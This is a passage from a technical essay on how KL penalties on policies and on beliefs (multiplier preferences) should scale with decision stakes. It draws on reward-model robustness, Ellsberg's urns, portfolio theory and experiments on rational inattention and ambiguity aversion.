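| s = 0.5 | √k | 5.2% | 31% | 69% |
| s = 1 | k | 5.2% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| s = 1.5 | k^1.5 | 5.2% | 2.1% | 1.7% |

Even when s is above 1, the chance of Act never drops below the default's 1%, because Act's stated reward is still higher than Hold's. Guarding against wrong rewards can therefore bring this agent back to its default, but can't make it Hold more often than the default does.

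Errors of fixed size (s = 0) come from sources unrelated to the size of the decision. For example, the designers may have forgotten a flat transaction fee, which is the same on a small payment and a large one. Or a grader may add half a point for a confident tone, however much the question is worth.

Errors grow in proportion to k (s = 1) when the mistake is in something that multiplies the payoffs, such as an exchange rate or a probability. For example, if Act succeeds only 70% of the time instead of 90%, its mean is −0.9k instead of 1.7k, an error of 2.6k.

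Some errors fall in between. When the stakes rise because one decision covers k similar cases, independent errors in those cases partly cancel, and the typical total error grows like √k. If all k cases share the same error, nothing cancels and s is 1 again. Errors can also grow faster than the stakes. For example, large invoices may attract more fraud than small ones, so a reward that ignores fraud would be further off per dollar on large invoices.

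Getting s wrong is harmful in either direction. Suppose two designers each believe that Act is worth 1.7 at ordinary stakes, when it is really worth −0.9. One forgot a flat fee of 2.6, and the other overestimated the chance of success. At k = 1 their agents do equally badly, losing 0.05 per decision on average. At k = 5 the true value of Act is 5.9 for the first designer and −4.5 for the second.

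| Source of the error, at k = 5 | Mean reward with τ = 1 | Mean reward with τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Flat fee (fixed error) | 5.8 | 0.3 |
| Wrong odds (proportional error) | −4.4 | −0.2 |

With a flat fee, the agent is right to leave its default as the stakes rise, because the fee matters less and less. Scaling τ up would lose most of the gain. With wrong odds, the agent at τ = 1 takes a large loss. At k = 5 it is guaranteed a mean reward of 3.9, but only for errors within the opponent's limit, and this error is far outside it.

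Most real rewards probably contain both kinds of error. If half of τ guards against fixed errors and half against proportional ones, the right penalty is 0.5 + 0.5k. The agent then Acts 15% of the time at k = 5 and 18% at k = 10, and never more than 23% however high the stakes go. Any proportional part eventually stops the loss of caution, but a smaller part stops it only at higher stakes.

For the agent that handles invoices, errors proportional to invoice size would justify scaling τ to each invoice. Treating rewards as evidence led to the same rule. The two readings agree only at s = 1.

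### Whether the reading adds anything

A sceptic could reply that the game only restates the penalty. For every policy, the worst case in the game equals the penalized objective, so the two descriptions predict the same behavior, and watching the agent could never reveal whether it is saving effort or guarding against bad rewards. Ortega and Lee more or less say this themselves, since they present the two forms as equivalent and suggest using whichever is easier to solve.

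Eysenbach and Levine prove a result that strengthens this objection. For any collection of possible reward functions, there is a single reward function that makes an agent with a randomness bonus choose a policy that is optimal in the worst case over the collection. The proof simply uses the logarithm of the desired policy's probabilities as the reward, which makes the agent reproduce that policy. The same method can make the agent reproduce a foolish policy. So the fact that a policy solves some game against an opponent is no evidence that it guards against the errors people actually worry about.

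For an agent with a given τ, the sceptic is right. The choice of reading matters only when someone has to decide how τ should change with the stakes. If τ is the effort of thinking, it should stay fixed. If it guards against wrong rewards, it should change with the size of the errors, which a designer can investigate by comparing rewards with the truth on small and large decisions. Unlike the other descriptions of the penalty, the duality shows which quantity to measure, but only measurement can establish how the errors of real reward models behave.

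Some experiments support tying τ to the error in the reward. Husain and colleagues trained simulated robots on rewards they had deliberately corrupted, then tested them on the true ones. In a pendulum swing-up task, they added about 5 to every reward of −5 or less, which made bad positions look acceptable. In a running task, they added about 3 to every reward of 0 or less. The regularizer was a bonus for randomness, and in both tasks a moderate bonus did better than either no bonus or the largest bonuses, as one would expect if τ should match the error. But they used only one size of corruption per task, so the experiments can't show whether the best τ grows with the errors.

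Later work is more explicit about the assumed errors. For example, *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states the size of the opponent's limit and gives the agent a bonus for spreading its visits over many states. According to *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), regularizers of this kind protect against errors that follow a pattern across states, while a penalty on the policy protects against more local errors. Designers can therefore choose a regularizer based on the kind of error they expect.

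The KL penalty is a rather blunt guard because what the opponent can take from an option depends on how rare the option is under the default, not on how doubtful its reward is. Suppose the default picks each of two options 1% of the time, and the company has audited the reward of one and guessed the reward of the other. The opponent's cap is 4.6 for both. Raising τ to protect against a wrong guess also holds the agent back from the audited option.

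Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, instead treat the reward as uncertain. Several reward models score the same reply, and an opponent can shift weight towards the lowest scores. If eight of ten models score a reply highly and two give it a low score, those two get more than a fifth of the weight. When the scores follow a bell curve, this amounts to subtracting their variance, divided by twice a coefficient, from their mean, so a reply loses nothing if the models all give it the same score.

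Hahami and colleagues set that coefficient equal to τ for simplicity, but they note that the two serve different purposes and need not be equal. Raising τ lets the opponent in the KL game take away more reward, whereas raising the coefficient on reward doubt makes the deduction for that doubt smaller. If a developer tied them together and raised τ to get more protection on important decisions, the model would stay closer to its default but would also be less cautious about replies on which the reward models disagree.

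## Doubt about outcomes: when higher stakes bring more caution

An agent can trust its rewards completely and still be unsure how likely each outcome is. In the running example, Act loses 10 with probability 0.1, but such a probability is usually an estimate, and the true value may be higher. One of economists' main formulas for ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, also contains a KL divergence, but between two beliefs instead of two policies. Under that formula, raising the stakes makes the agent stop choosing Act. In this section, "caution" means avoiding bad outcomes, unless the text mentions the default.

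### Ellsberg's urns

The standard illustration comes from Daniel Ellsberg, published in 1961. Strzalecki (2011), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Multiplier Preferences*, describes it with two urns of 100 balls each. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, while the other holds red and black balls in unknown proportions. A bet pays $100 if a ball drawn from a given urn is the color the bettor named. With either urn, most people don't mind which color they bet on, but most strictly prefer betting on red from the known urn to betting on red from the unknown one.

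No expected-utility maximizer would choose this way. Someone who is indifferent between betting on red and on black in the unknown urn must give each color a probability of one half. That is also the probability of red in the known urn, so betting on red should be equally good in either urn.

One can explain the choices without a single probability, for instance by assuming that the person considers a range of odds for the unknown urn. One can also keep the probability of one half and suppose that people dislike uncertainty more when nobody has told them the odds. Strzalecki shows that the KL divergence formula fits both explanations.

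### A price on pessimism

Hansen and Sargent (2001), in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty*, introduced that formula, which economists now call multiplier preferences. The decision-maker has a best guess q about the odds but doesn't fully trust it. To be safe, they imagine an opponent who replaces q with other odds p, chosen to make an act look as bad as possible. The opponent pays θ for each nat by which p diverges from q, so the act is worth

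V = min over p of { E_p[u] + θ·KL(p‖q) }

where u is utility, a number that scores each outcome by how much the decision-maker values it. (The rewards of the running example will serve as utilities.) A high θ means a lot of trust in the best guess, and if θ is infinite the formula reduces to ordinary expected utility.

The minimum has a closed form. Define new odds p* by multiplying the best-guess probability of each outcome s by exp(−u(s)/θ), then dividing by the total, Z = E_q[exp(−u/θ)], so that they add up to 1. Substituting p* into the definition of divergence gives, for any p,

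E_p[u] + θ·KL(p‖q) = θ·KL(p‖p*) − θ·ln Z

Only the first term on the right depends on p, and it reaches its minimum of zero when p = p*. What remains is the value of the act:

V = −θ · ln E_q[ exp(−u/θ) ]

The opponent's factor exp(−u/θ) has the same form as the KL-regularized agent's exp(r/τ), but its minus sign puts more weight on bad outcomes instead of good options.

When θ = 10 and the stakes are ordinary, the opponent raises the probability of a loss from 10% to 29%, which lowers Act's mean to −0.77. This change is a KL divergence of 0.14 nats, so the opponent's penalty is 10 × 0.14 = 1.40. Adding the penalty to the mean gives Act a value of 0.63. Hold is worth 0 whatever the odds, so the agent chooses Act.

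Now multiply every utility by k. Taking k outside the minimum gives

V = k · min over p of { E_p[u] + (θ/k)·KL(p‖q) }

so multiplying the stakes by k has the same effect on choice as dividing θ by k. The agent trusts its best guess less when more is at stake.

| k | Act's mean under the best guess | Loss probability the opponent picks | Act's value with θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 18% | 0.62 |
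| 1 | 1.7 | 29% | 0.63 |
| 1.41 | 2.4 | 41% | about 0 |
| 2 | 3.4 | 60% | −2.09 |
| 5 | 8.5 | 99% | −27.1 |

As the stakes k increase, the value of Act rises to a peak of 0.72 near k = 0.76, then falls to zero near k = 1.41. Above that point the agent chooses Hold, even though Act's mean under the best guess keeps growing.

An opponent who shifts the probabilities matters more as stakes rise, unlike the one who altered the rewards, because the penalty for a given shift stays fixed while its effect grows with the stakes. Moving one percentage point of probability from winning to losing lowers Act's mean by 0.13 at ordinary stakes and by 1.3 at ten times those stakes.

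As with τ, multiplying both utilities and θ by the same factor changes the units, not the stakes. Under Strzalecki's first theorem, two descriptions of a decision-maker represent the same preferences exactly when their best guesses are identical, one utility function is α times the other plus a constant, and its θ is also α times the other θ. At k = 2 and θ = 20, for example, Act is worth 1.27, twice its original 0.63, and the choice is the same. Strzalecki compares this to adjusting a coefficient of risk aversion when switching currencies. The table instead shows a real increase in stakes, because utilities rise while θ stays at 10.

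### Telling doubt from dislike of risk

All of this applies only to odds that the agent doubts. Suppose Act fails when a losing ball is drawn from an urn, and the agent knows that 10 of the 100 balls are losing. An agent with multiplier preferences evaluates known odds by ordinary expected utility, so Act is worth 1.7k and is the better choice at every k.

Without known odds for comparison, nobody could tell ambiguity aversion from ordinary risk aversion. The closed form ranks acts by the average of −exp(−u/θ), which is a more sharply curved utility function, and Strzalecki points out that a person who only ever faced unknown odds would look like an expected-utility maximizer who disliked risk more. With the two urns, you can work out the curvature of someone's utility from the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of the known-urn bet, and then work out θ from the smaller payment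 they would accept in place of the unknown-urn bet.

For example, suppose someone values money in proportion to its amount and would take $50 for the known-urn bet and $40 for the unknown-urn bet. The closed form gives a θ of about $122. With the same θ, a $1,000 bet is worth $500 to this person on the known urn but only $84 on the unknown urn. Raising the prize further adds almost nothing, because the value of the unknown-urn bet can never exceed θ·ln 2, which is also about $84. This seems implausible for anyone, though few people value large sums strictly in proportion either. The prediction is precise enough for experimenters to test by raising the prizes.

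### A limit instead of a price

The older theory of ambiguity aversion is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler set out in 1989. The decision-maker has a fixed set of probability distributions and ranks each act by its lowest expected utility over the set. They consider every distribution in the set without penalty and ignore all others.

If the probability of a loss is p, Act is worth k·(3 − 13p), which is positive when p is below 3/13, or about 23%. If the agent thinks the probability could be as high as 0.20, Act is worth 0.4k at worst, so the agent Acts at every k. If the probability could be as high as 0.25, Act is worth −0.25k at worst, so the agent Holds at every k. Raising the stakes magnifies the value of Act but never changes its sign. Likewise, a maxmin bettor who would accept $40 in exchange for the $100 bet on the unknown urn would accept $400 for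 a $1,000 bet.

At k = 2, the agent with θ = 10 refuses Act. Suppose it is instead offered a fair coin toss, where it Acts on heads and Holds on tails. The toss halves its expected payoff both in the case where Act would win and in the case where Act would lose. This is equivalent to returning to k = 1, so the agent prefers the toss to Holding. A maxmin agent that refuses Act also refuses the toss. The axioms behind maxmin preferences require the ranking of two acts to stay the same when both are mixed with the same sure payoff, in any proportion. The axioms behind multiplier preferences require only that the ranking stay the same when the sure payoff changes and the proportion is held constant.

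The maxmin agent's set can also be defined as all distributions within a certain KL divergence of the best guess. In the running example, a limit of 0.044 nats allows loss probabilities up to 0.20, and 0.092 nats allows up to 0.25. Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, studied this version alongside the one with a KL penalty and showed how to convert between them. The penalty per nat, θ, that matches a given limit is the rate at which the agent's worst-case value falls as the limit loosens. So for any one decision problem, an economist can pick a θ that leads to the same choice as the limit.

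But the match holds only for that one problem. Pathak (2002), in *Notes on Robust Portfolio Choice*, stresses that it holds only at the best act and implies nothing about how the agent ranks the others. The match also changes with the stakes. The limit of 0.044 nats corresponds to a θ of 16 at k = 1 and 32 at k = 2, so an agent with a fixed limit behaves as though its θ grew in proportion to k. An agent with a fixed θ of 10 behaves as though its limit had loosened from 0.14 nats at k = 1 to 0.75 nats at k = 2. Raising the stakes therefore makes the agent more cautious under a fixed KL penalty on beliefs but not under a fixed KL limit, although the two look like forms of the same idea.

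### How wrong could the odds be?

Whether θ or the limit should stay fixed depends on what the doubt is about. Suppose the best guess of 10% comes from ten earlier attempts, one of which failed. That record would be about half as likely if the true failure rate were 25%, so it is only weak evidence against 25%. It would be nearly 250 times less likely at a rate of 60%, yet an agent with θ = 10 prepares for that rate at k = 2. As with rewards read as evidence, higher stakes don't change the evidence, so the range of believable failure rates should stay the same, which favors a fixed limit.

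Economists who use multiplier preferences tie θ to evidence. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2017), Kasa and Lei follow a common method and choose θ by calculating how often someone with a realistic amount of data would confuse the feared odds with the best guess. If θ is fixed, the calculation holds only for the stakes at which it was done, whereas with a limit on beliefs it holds for every level of stakes.

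An agent whose limit allows for a 25% chance of loss refuses Act even at k = 0.01, when it can lose at most 0.1. It seems more reasonable to refuse large gambles at uncertain odds but accept tiny ones, as an agent with a fixed penalty θ does. A limit's cutoff is also arbitrary, since the agent may fully count a 25% chance of loss but ignore a 26% chance, whereas a penalty gradually reduces the influence of far-fetched odds. The limit also ought to tighten as the agent gathers data. Pathak complains that the agent in Hansen and Sargent's robust-control models never learns how imprecise its information is.

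At very high stakes, an agent with a fixed θ becomes close to paranoid. As k grows, the value of each act comes to depend almost entirely on its worst possible outcome, and making that outcome less likely raises the value only logarithmically. Suppose Act fails once in a billion attempts instead of once in ten. With θ = 10, the agent still refuses it once k passes 20.7, turning down a nearly certain gain of 62 because of a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 207.

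The same agent ignores any disaster to which its best guess, q, gives a probability of exactly zero. Any belief that allows the disaster is then infinitely far from q, so the opponent can't choose it, however low the penalty on distance from q. The best guess must give a danger some probability, however small, before a multiplier agent will guard against it.

### One agent with both penalties

A single agent can have both KL terms. In *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues (2016) gave an agent one penalty for moving its policy away from a default and another for moving its beliefs away from a best guess. They weight the penalties by 1/α and 1/β. In the notation used here, τ = 1/α, and θ = −1/β when the agent is pessimistic, which corresponds to a negative β. An agent with a positive β is optimistic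 and leans towards the best case. Researchers sometimes want optimism because it leads a learning agent to explore.

The best policy follows in two steps. The agent first works out what each option is worth under doubt, using the closed form, and then treats the result as the reward in the usual KL-regularized policy:

π(a) = π0(a) · exp( V(a)/τ ) / Z, with V(a) = −θ · ln E_q[ exp(−k·u(a)/θ) ]

In their model, the agent is uncertain about how its environment works, and chance events with known odds don't make it more cautious. In the running example, suppose Act either always pays 3 or always loses 10, and the agent assigns these possibilities probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The opponent can choose different odds for each option, so a coin toss no longer helps. Set τ = 1 and θ = 10.

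| k | Chance of Act: KL penalty alone, 1% default | Both penalties, 1% default | Both penalties, 99% default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2% | 1.9% | 99.5% |
| 1.41 | 10% | 1.0% | 99% |
| 2 | 23% | 0.12% | 92% |
| 3 | 62% | 0.0002% | 1.7% |

With both penalties and a 1% default, the chance of Act first rises slightly, to 2.0% near k = 0.76, then falls back to 1% at k = 1.41 and keeps falling. Unlike an agent with only the KL penalty on its policy, this one returns to its default as stakes rise and then becomes more cautious than the default. The penalty τ still determines how closely the agent follows its own valuation, and it follows more closely as k grows, but above k = 1.41 it values Act less than the safe option.

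In the last column, the default is dangerous and Acts 99% of the time. Doubt about the odds overrides this default, so the agent nearly always Holds by k = 3, which scaling up τ could not have achieved.

This result depends on θ staying fixed as the stakes grow. If θ is replaced by a limit that allows a loss probability of up to 0.20, Act is worth 0.4k, and the agent chooses it 1.5% of the time at k = 1, 6.9% at k = 5 and 36% at k = 10. Doubt then slows the agent's move away from the default but doesn't stop it. With a limit of 0.25, Act is worth −0.25k, and the agent chooses it only 0.08% of the time at k = 10. A designer who wants doubt to offset the default's weakening influence therefore needs either a fixed θ or a limit loose enough to give Act a negative value even at low stakes.

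Grau-Moya and colleagues extend the agent to sequences of decisions and prove that value iteration, a standard planning algorithm, converges to a unique solution. Several familiar planners are special cases of this agent. If τ is zero and θ is infinite, the agent maximizes expected reward under its best guess, and if both are zero, it considers only the worst case.

### Does doubt grow with wealth?

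Economists' longest-running debate about scaling θ is in investment theory, where stakes are naturally measured in money. An investor who puts half of $10 million into shares has ten times as many dollars at risk as one who puts in half of $1 million. If both have the same θ, one might expect the richer investor to be more fearful.

That does not necessarily follow, because utility need not be proportional to dollars. The usual model of investors has a coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people grow richer. The value of an extra dollar is proportional to w^(−γ), where w is wealth, so every dollar is worth the same at γ = 0, and utility is the logarithm of wealth at γ = 1. A bet of a fixed share of wealth risks an amount of money proportional to w, so the utility at stake is proportional to w^(1−γ).

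| Relative risk aversion γ | Utility at stake when wealth and bet are both ten times as large |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times as much |
| 1 | the same |
| 1.31 | about half as much |
| 3 | a hundredth as much |

Most estimates put γ above 1. If they are right, rich investors have less utility at stake than poor investors who invest the same share of their wealth, so with θ fixed, the rich are less fearful.

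Kasa and Lei use this to explain part of the rise in American inequality since about 1980. They write the penalty θ as 1/ε and keep it the same for everyone. People in their model begin adult life with equal wealth, die at random, and divide their savings between a safe asset and a risky venture of their own, whose average return they doubt. The imagined opponent in effect lowers that return. Kasa and Lei prove that, to a first approximation, the reduction shrinks as wealth grows if and only if γ exceeds 1.

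With γ at 1.31, a newcomer acts as if the venture's return were about 0.6 percentage points below the best guess and invests 65% of their wealth in it. Someone who becomes about ten times as rich invests everything in it. The unluckiest people fear a shortfall of more than one percentage point and invest only about 30%, so they earn low returns and stay poor. Because the venture pays more on average than the safe asset, richer people tend to earn higher returns and grow richer. Adding doubt to the model raises the richest 1%'s share of all wealth from 24.3% to 36.9%, compared with an actual share of about 40% in recent years.

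The model fits other data less well. It takes about 60 years to move between these two distributions with doubt and 200 without it, while the real change took 35 to 40. The model also predicts that the rich save a slightly smaller share of their wealth than the poor, when in fact they save a larger one. Kasa and Lei show that a different utility function can reverse this prediction. They also cite survey data in which the top 1% hold about 80% of their wealth in risky assets and everyone else about 40%. A fixed θ predicts such a gap, but rich people could have many other reasons to put more of their wealth in risky assets, so the data can't show that fading doubt is the cause.

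Most of the literature has instead followed Maenhout (2004), in *Robust Portfolio Rules and Asset Pricing*, and removed the effect of wealth. Maenhout makes θ proportional to (1 − γ) times the value function, which is the total utility the investor can expect from now on. This quantity grows or shrinks as w^(1−γ), exactly like the utility at stake, so the ratio between stakes and θ never changes. The share of wealth invested in the risky asset becomes

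(μ − r) / ( (γ + λ)·σ² )

where μ − r is the asset's expected return above the safe rate, σ² is its variance and λ is a constant that measures the investor's doubt. Without doubt λ is zero, so doubt has the same effect as extra risk aversion. With Kasa and Lei's figures for returns, a λ of about 1.33 reproduces the newcomer's 65%, and the share would then stay at 65% however rich or poor the investor became. Maenhout found that doubt of this form sharply reduces the demand for shares, and that reasonable parameters can account for shares returning 4 to 6 percentage points a year more than safe assets.

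Pathak, responding to an earlier version of Maenhout's paper, objected that the change is more than a rescaling. Economists had justified multiplier preferences partly through maxmin expected utility, because a constant θ can stand in for a fixed limit on beliefs, and a fixed limit defines a maxmin agent. Once θ varies with the value function, the theorem that connects θ to the limit no longer applies, and Pathak saw no remaining theory of choice that would explain why anyone should have such preferences. If investors' portfolios should not depend on wealth, Pathak argued, economists should derive this from the preferences themselves instead of adjusting θ until the equations can be solved.

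Pathak's own proposal was to limit the divergence of beliefs to η nats at every moment. The investor then acts as though the expected return were lower by σ·√(2η). This investor is a true maxmin agent, and its portfolio doesn't depend on wealth either. With a single risky asset, one can choose η to match Maenhout's 65%, but the two rules give different portfolios once returns change. If the expected return above the safe rate doubles, Maenhout's investor doubles the share in the risky asset, while Pathak's roughly triples it. If it halves, Maenhout's investor halves the share, while Pathak's holds none of the risky asset.

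Two decades later, Balter, Maenhout and Xing (2023) answered the objection in *Model Ambiguity versus Model Misspecification in Dynamic Portfolio Choice and Asset Pricing*. They start from a KL limit on beliefs, derive the corresponding θ, and prove that it is proportional to w^(1−γ), as in Maenhout's rule. In the running example, a limit of 0.044 nats similarly implied a θ of 16k. Scaling θ with the utility at stake therefore preserves the link to maxmin expected utility, because a fixed limit requires that scaling and a constant θ departs from it.

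In one example, a risky asset gains 25% with probability 0.7 and otherwise loses 20%, while a safe asset pays 2.5%. An investor with γ = 2 who trusts these odds puts about 95% of their wealth into the risky asset. A limit of 0.01 nats over two periods lowers that share to roughly 70%, and a limit of 0.04 nats lowers it to roughly 55%, whatever the investor's wealth.

Balter and colleagues show that Maenhout's rule covers only doubt about how high returns are on average. An investor may also doubt whether one year's return is independent of the last. A single limit over the whole horizon allows for this, since the imagined opponent can save some pessimism for the situations where it will do most harm. An investor with γ above 1 then fears that losses will follow losses, grows more pessimistic after a bad year, and may eventually stop holding shares. This investor's doubt therefore varies with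 recent returns, not with wealth. Maenhout, Vedolin and Xing (2020), in *Generalized Robustness and Dynamic Pessimism*, reach a similar conclusion by replacing KL divergence with a broader family of measures, and their estimates of pessimism from survey data rise and fall with the business cycle.

Kasa and Lei's investors and Maenhout's differ in whether θ changes with the stakes, but in both models the stakes are amounts of utility, and the same sum of money can be worth very different amounts of utility. If a shopkeeper with $20,000 and a company with $2 million both have logarithmic utility, losing $10,000 lowers the shopkeeper's utility by 0.69 and the company's by 0.005, a nearly 140-fold difference. An AI agent whose reward is an amount of money values every dollar equally, as in the top row of the table. With a fixed θ, it would be as wary of a $10,000 loss when handling the company's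 invoices as when handling the shopkeeper's.

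## How people respond when stakes rise

Experimenters can multiply a prize, hold everything else fixed, and see whether people respond as these formulas predict. People who face a fixed penalty per unit of information should become much more accurate as the prize grows, while people with a fixed capacity for attention should not become more accurate at all. An ambiguity-averse person with a fixed θ should grow warier of unknown odds, while one who follows maxmin should not.

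### Looking harder for a larger prize

In *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, Dean and Neligh (2018) showed 52 students screens of 100 red and blue balls. Each screen was equally likely to have 49 or 51 red balls, and the student had to say which. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could be almost certain of the answer.

A correct answer earned 5, 40, 70 or 95 probability points, and each point gave a 1% chance of winning $40. Dean and Neligh paid in probability points because people may not value a second dollar as much as the first. Under expected utility, a 40% chance of a prize is worth eight times as much as a 5% chance, so the four levels scale the stakes by k = 1, 8, 14 and 19.

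In Matějka and McKay's model, which charges a fixed price τ per nat of information, the log-odds of a correct answer in this task equal the prize divided by τ:

ln( P/(1 − P) ) = prize/τ

At 5 points the students were right 67% of the time, which gives log-odds of 0.71 and a τ of about 7.1 points per nat. At 40 points the log-odds should be eight times as large, or 5.7, so the students should be right 99.7% of the time, but they were right 71% of the time.

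| Prize (points) | Observed accuracy | Accuracy predicted from the 5-point result | τ that fits the observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 67% | 7.1 |
| 40 | 71% | 99.7% | 45 |
| 70 | 72% | over 99.99% | 74 |
| 95 | 75% | over 99.99% | 86 |

The students looked more carefully when more was at stake, but the increase was far smaller than a fixed τ implies. To match their answers, τ has to rise twelvefold as the prize rises nineteenfold.

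Averaging over different people could produce some of this gap. Suppose half of a group has τ = 0.2 and the other half has τ = 10, and one option is better than the other by 1. The group picks the better option 76% of the time at k = 1 and 81% at k = 5. Someone who fitted a single τ to the first figure would predict 99.7% for the second, even though everyone in the group follows the formula exactly.

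Dean and Neligh's students differed a great deal. Some were barely better than chance at both the lowest and the highest prize, and others were nearly perfect even for 5 points. But the shortfall also appears within individuals. Dean and Neligh used each student's accuracy at one prize to predict the same student's accuracy at a higher one. In 66 of 221 such comparisons, accuracy improved significantly less than predicted, and in only 8 did it improve significantly more. Twenty-one students showed no significant departure in either direction, so the formula may describe some people reasonably well.

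These results are evidence against a constant cost per nat, but not against the broader idea that people weigh effort against reward. That idea requires only that accuracy not fall as the prize rises, and 81% of the students passed both this test and a second one, which checks whether people make good use of what they have learned. Dean and Neligh got a better fit with more flexible cost functions, in which each additional nat can cost more than the last, especially if these functions also make similar quantities harder to tell apart. In another of their experiments, people made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to the cutoff, whereas the KL-based cost treats telling 51 from 50 as no harder than telling 60 from 50.

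A student could also become more accurate without learning more, by choosing less carelessly. Dean and Neligh have some evidence against this from an experiment that changed the options but not the stakes. They offered 28 people a sure 50 points or a bet that paid slightly more if the screen showed 51 red balls and less if it showed 49. With so little to gain, people had hardly any reason to look at the screen. Dean and Neligh then added a third option, which paid 100 points for 49 red balls and nothing for 51. On screens with 51 red balls, people now chose the original bet 56% of the time, up from 28%. A KL-regularized agent with fixed rewards and a fixed default would choose the original bet less often, because a new option can only take probability away from the old ones. The new option apparently gave people a reason to look, and what they saw often favored the bet.

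### Testing for a fixed capacity

Some economists assume that people have a fixed capacity for attention, instead of assuming that they can always pay more attention with more effort. Under this assumption, a person has a fixed set of ways to learn, and a larger prize can change which one they choose but can't add new ones. *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning* (Caplin, Martin and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this assumption that doesn't require knowing what anyone saw or believed.

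Call two versions of a task i and j. Let P_i(a, ω) be the share of rounds in version i in which the true state is ω and the person chooses a, and let u_i be the payoffs in version i. If capacity is fixed, then for every pair of versions, including a version paired with itself,

Σ_a Σ_ω P_i(a, ω)·u_i(a, ω) ≥ Σ_a max_b Σ_ω P_j(a, ω)·u_i(b, ω)

The left side is what people earned in version i. The right side is what they would have earned there by paying attention as they did in version j and then making the best use of what they learned. If the right side is larger, they passed up a better way of learning, which contradicts the assumption. Caplin and colleagues call the condition No Improving Switches.

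In Dean and Neligh's ball task, students earned an average of 3.34 points per question when the prize was 5 points. They would have earned 3.56 if they had been as accurate as they were when the prize was 40. They were evidently capable of that accuracy, so the condition fails. This is easy to explain if attention takes effort, because the extra accuracy was worth only about 0.2 points at the lower prize but about 1.6 at the higher one.

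When only the size of the prize changes, the condition requires accuracy to stay exactly the same. Caplin and colleagues checked this with data from three earlier sets of experiments, which used five tasks. People judged ball colors, whether a display held more seven-sided or nine-sided polygons, whether three or four of seven equations were correct, how many dots were on a screen (38 to 42), and which of five angles they were looking at (35 to 55 degrees, in steps of 5).

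The table below adds a calculation of how much τ would have to grow to fit each result. τ would stay the same if the penalty per nat were constant, and would grow by the same factor as the prize if capacity were fixed.

| Task | Increase in prize | Accuracy, lowest to highest prize | Increase in fitted τ | Fixed capacity rejected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | about 7-fold | 48% to 71% | about 4-fold | Yes |
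| Ball colors | 19-fold | 67% to 75% | 12-fold | Yes |
| Polygons | 32-fold | 63% to 68% | 23-fold | Yes |
| Equations | 19-fold | 83% to 84% | 18-fold | No |
| Angles | about 7-fold | 45% to 44% | about 7-fold | No |

The result for equations is weak evidence for a fixed capacity. People were already right more than 80% of the time for the smaller prize, which left little room for improvement, and the experiment had only two prize levels.

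The result for angles is harder to dismiss, because a shortage of data is unlikely to explain it. The same 81 people did the dot and angle tasks, with the same range of prizes and 100 questions of each kind. Their accuracy rose by about half on the dots but hardly changed on the angles. Caplin and colleagues point out that people can check an answer by counting the dots again, whereas staring longer at an angle may not help. They also mention that people might be able to judge angles better but not find the effort worthwhile for prizes of this size. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which imply different behavior at much higher stakes.

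If τ grows as k^s, as in the earlier discussion of reward errors, s is between about 0.7 and 1 in these tasks. People behave much more like an agent whose penalty grows with the stakes than like one whose penalty stays fixed. They knew exactly what a correct answer would earn, and the rising difficulty of seeing more is enough to explain the pattern, so it doesn't show that they were guarding against wrong rewards.

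### When the other player is also imprecise

In a game, larger payoffs affect each player directly and also change how each player expects the others to act. The best-known theory of imprecise play is quantal response equilibrium. In its logit version, each player chooses an option with probability proportional to exp(λ × expected payoff) and correctly anticipates that the others do the same. This is the policy of a KL-regularized agent with a uniform default and τ = 1/λ.

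For example, suppose two players each show heads or tails. The first earns 4 if both show heads, 1 if both show tails, and otherwise nothing. The second earns 1 if the coins differ, and otherwise nothing. In the Nash equilibrium, the first shows heads half the time and the second 20% of the time. Multiplying all the payoffs by ten does not change these figures. In the logit equilibrium with τ = 1, the first player shows heads 72% of the time and the second 39%. At ten times the stakes, these figures fall to 57% and 21%, much closer to the Nash equilibrium.

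McKelvey, Weber and Palfrey (1999), in *The Effects of Payoff Magnitude and Heterogeneity on Behavior in 2x2 Games*, tested this prediction in similar lopsided games and found little support for it. Play did not vary with payoff size as a constant λ requires, even though quantal response equilibrium usually fits such games much better than Nash equilibrium does.

McKelvey and colleagues then let players differ in how precisely they respond, and the theory fit significantly better. A group's average behavior can change slowly as stakes rise even when each person's τ is constant, as in the example of a group with two values of τ. A λ estimated from a group at one payoff level is therefore a poor guide to how that group will play for much larger sums.

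### Wariness of unknown odds

In 2002 Charles Holt and Susan Laury found that people became more risk averse as the payoffs of gambles with known probabilities increased. This complicates any test of ambiguity aversion, because if a larger prize makes people more reluctant to bet on an urn with unknown contents, the cause could be either risk aversion or ambiguity aversion.

One solution is to ask people what known chance of winning a prize they consider as good as an ambiguous bet on the same prize. This chance is called the matching probability. Risk aversion cancels out because the prize is the same in both bets. *Measuring ambiguity attitude* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2017) used matching probabilities from more than 5,000 people in the Netherlands and the United States to estimate multiplier preferences. The ambiguous bet paid 15 euros or dollars if a ball drawn from an urn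 of 100 yellow and purple balls, in unknown proportions, was the winning color. An ambiguity-neutral person would answer 50%, but the median was 40.6% in the Dutch sample and 47.0% in the American one.

Baillon and colleagues used only this one prize, so their data can't show whether θ stays fixed. But their estimates can be turned into predictions. Write x for the prize divided by θ. The closed form for multiplier preferences then gives a matching probability of

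r = −(1/x) · ln( (1 + e^(−x))/2 )

The Dutch median implies a θ of about €19, and the American median implies one of about $62. If both values of θ stay fixed and people value money in proportion to its amount, the matching probabilities at higher prizes would be as follows.

| Prize (euros or dollars) | Dutch median | American median |
|---|---|---|
| 15 (measured) | 40.6% | 47.0% |
| 30 | 32% | 44% |
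| 150 | 9% | 25% |
| 1,500 | 0.9% | 2.9% |

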